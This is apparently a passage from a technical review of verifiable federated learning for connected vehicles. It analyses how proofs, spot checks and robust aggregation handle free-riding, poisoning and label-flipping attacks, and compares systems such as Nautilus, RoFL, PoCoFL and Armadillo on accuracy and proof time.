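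The proofs are quick because they leave out the training and cover only a counter of training passes, the hash of the compressed update and the number of bits. A vehicle could therefore skip training, set the counter to five, send random numbers in the right format and pass. This is a serious gap, since Wu and colleagues name such free-riding as a main threat. They left the training out because converting it into a form the proof system can handle would take a great deal of computation. The proofs also don't show whether a vehicle described its computer truthfully.

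If a spot check did expose every cheat, a vehicle that cheated in $R$ rounds would be caught with probability

$$1 - (1-0.05)^{R}.$$

The chance of catching an attacker is 99.4% over 100 rounds. But a round in the ten-vehicle test took 9.9 seconds, so only five fit into a 50-second visit, and the chance for one visit is 23%. The results for groups of attackers are also weaker than they appear. With five attackers among 50 vehicles, detection took 4.41 rounds on average. That is almost exactly the expected wait until a check hits any one of the five, so the other four would still be taking part.

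The records constrain the roadside unit even less. The hash of its plan shows that it did not change the plan later, but not that the plan was fair. The protocol lets either the vehicle or the roadside unit record the hash of the vehicle's update. A vehicle that recorded the hash itself can point to that record, but the roadside unit can still claim that the update never arrived. The roadside unit also never has to prove which updates it averaged. None of the experiments included a dishonest roadside unit.

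What the experiments do show is a large gain in efficiency. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs, divided unevenly among 50 vehicles:

| | Accuracy | Total time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 80.5% | 4,682 s | 68.1 GB |
| zkFL, with proofs in every round | 80.4% | 5,853 s | 68.2 GB |
| Nautilus | 79.1% | 1,876 s | 11.4 GB |

Most of this comes from compression and from matching the work to each vehicle. For a car with a 10-megabit connection, using 16-bit numbers both ways and sending only 30% of the changes would cut the transmission time for ResNet-18 from 68 seconds to about 22, ignoring the data needed to identify those changes.

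Blockchain operations took up 1.6% of the time in a round with ten vehicles. The breakdown behind this figure doesn't list proof creation, which takes a checked vehicle 3 to 5 seconds. With ten vehicles, about 40% of rounds would include at least one check. In those rounds, the roadside unit would have to either wait for the proof or average first and remove the vehicle's update later if the proof fails.

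### Proving that the edge node screened correctly

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) requires the aggregator to prove that it screened and combined the updates correctly. Clients scale their updates to equal length and send them to the aggregator along with the original lengths. They also publish commitments to all these values on a public record that nobody can erase. The aggregator checks the scaling and drops any update whose cosine similarity to the sum of all the scaled updates is below a public threshold $T$. It then averages the rest at their original lengths and produces a proof covering every step. Anyone checking the proof uses all the commitments signed before the deadline, so the aggregator cannot leave out an update without being detected, as a roadside unit could in Nautilus.

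Square roots and divisions are expensive to prove, so the cosine test for an update $u$ and the sum $\bar u$ becomes

$$(u\cdot\bar u)^2 \ge T^2\,\|u\|^2\,\|\bar u\|^2 \quad\text{and}\quad u\cdot\bar u \ge 0.$$

If $u$ is (3, 4), $\bar u$ points along (4, 3) and $T$ is 0.9, the first condition is $576 \ge 506.25$, and the update passes. The reversed update (−3, −4) also gives 576, but its dot product with (4, 3) is −24, so it fails the second condition.

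This simple rule lost an average of 2.7 percentage points of accuracy across six attacks and three datasets, compared with 2.8 for the median and 4.1 for Krum. None of the datasets were about driving. The proofs took minutes and hundreds of megabytes.

The aggregator still receives every update in readable form, so this design gives up the privacy that secure aggregation provides. Lesaignoux and colleagues also hide the list of rejected clients from everyone, including those clients, because attackers could use it to adjust their updates until they only just pass. The owner of a car that had driven on an icy road could therefore confirm that the edge node had followed its rule, but would not learn that the rule had excluded the car's update.

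### Correct training on false labels

A vehicle can also prove facts about its private data. In one use of the *PoCoFL* framework (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026), a client commits to its dataset and proves that its model's loss on those data is below a limit. This would improve on the loss test by Zhang and colleagues, in which a vehicle could misreport its loss. Under a model-poisoning attack, the shared model reached 49.4% accuracy after 100 rounds with the limit enforced and 33.1% without it.

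Proving that a car followed the training rules would not stop label flipping. Suppose a car commits to 1,000 road images, including 100 of standing water that its owner has labelled "dry". The car trains exactly as instructed, its model learns the false labels, and the loss is low. Its proof is valid, and even a proof of every training step would be valid, because the car carried out the training correctly.

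George and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs do not show that the committed data are genuine. They suggest that clients register their datasets when they join, which would stop them from swapping in other data later. But a car constantly collects new images, so it would have to keep registering them. Its camera could sign each image at capture to rule out invented ones, but a person or program adds the label afterwards, and that label could be accidentally or deliberately wrong.

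### Fitting a proof into 50 seconds

Newer methods have made length proofs faster for small models. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) combines these proofs with secure aggregation in three rounds of messages, where an earlier system typically needed 9 to 13. The table compares how long a client takes to create one proof.

| System | What the client proves | Time to create |
|---|---|---|
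| RoFL | Length of an update with 262,000 parameters | 157 s, or 514 s on a weaker machine |
| Armadillo | Length of an update with about 16,000 parameters | about 15 s |
| PoCoFL | Loss on committed data | 80 s |
| Nautilus | Training settings | 3–5 s |

A car that spends at most 50 seconds in range could not finish the RoFL or PoCoFL proof before leaving. RoFL also needs a 75-megabyte upload, which takes another minute at 10 megabits per second. Computing time and upload size both grow in proportion to the model, so ResNet-18 would need nearly two hours of computing and an upload of about 3 gigabytes. If the limit applies to each parameter separately, the edge node can wait until the vehicle has committed to all the parameters and then ask for proofs about a random sample. This cuts the computing time from 154 seconds to 9, but the upload is still 51 megabytes and the sample could miss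 an attack that changes very few parameters.

Armadillo would fit, with an upload of 660 kilobytes. But a model with 16,000 parameters is smaller than even the small digit network that Wang and colleagues used, and Ma and colleagues measured these times on a fast laptop processor. Armadillo also relies on a committee of 512 clients to unlock each total, so it suits a central server with thousands of vehicles far better than a roadside unit with five.

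The car could, however, upload the update and the commitments before leaving range and send the proof later over the mobile network. The commitments would prevent it from changing the update in the meantime. RoFL already has an option to start the next round while the server is still checking the last one, and to go back if a proof fails. With cars the delay could be much longer, and the roadside unit might have to undo many rounds. It could instead hold each update back until the proof arrives, but the model would be stale by then. Holding it back is probably safer, because an attacker who is about to change pseudonyms has no reason to send the proof at all.
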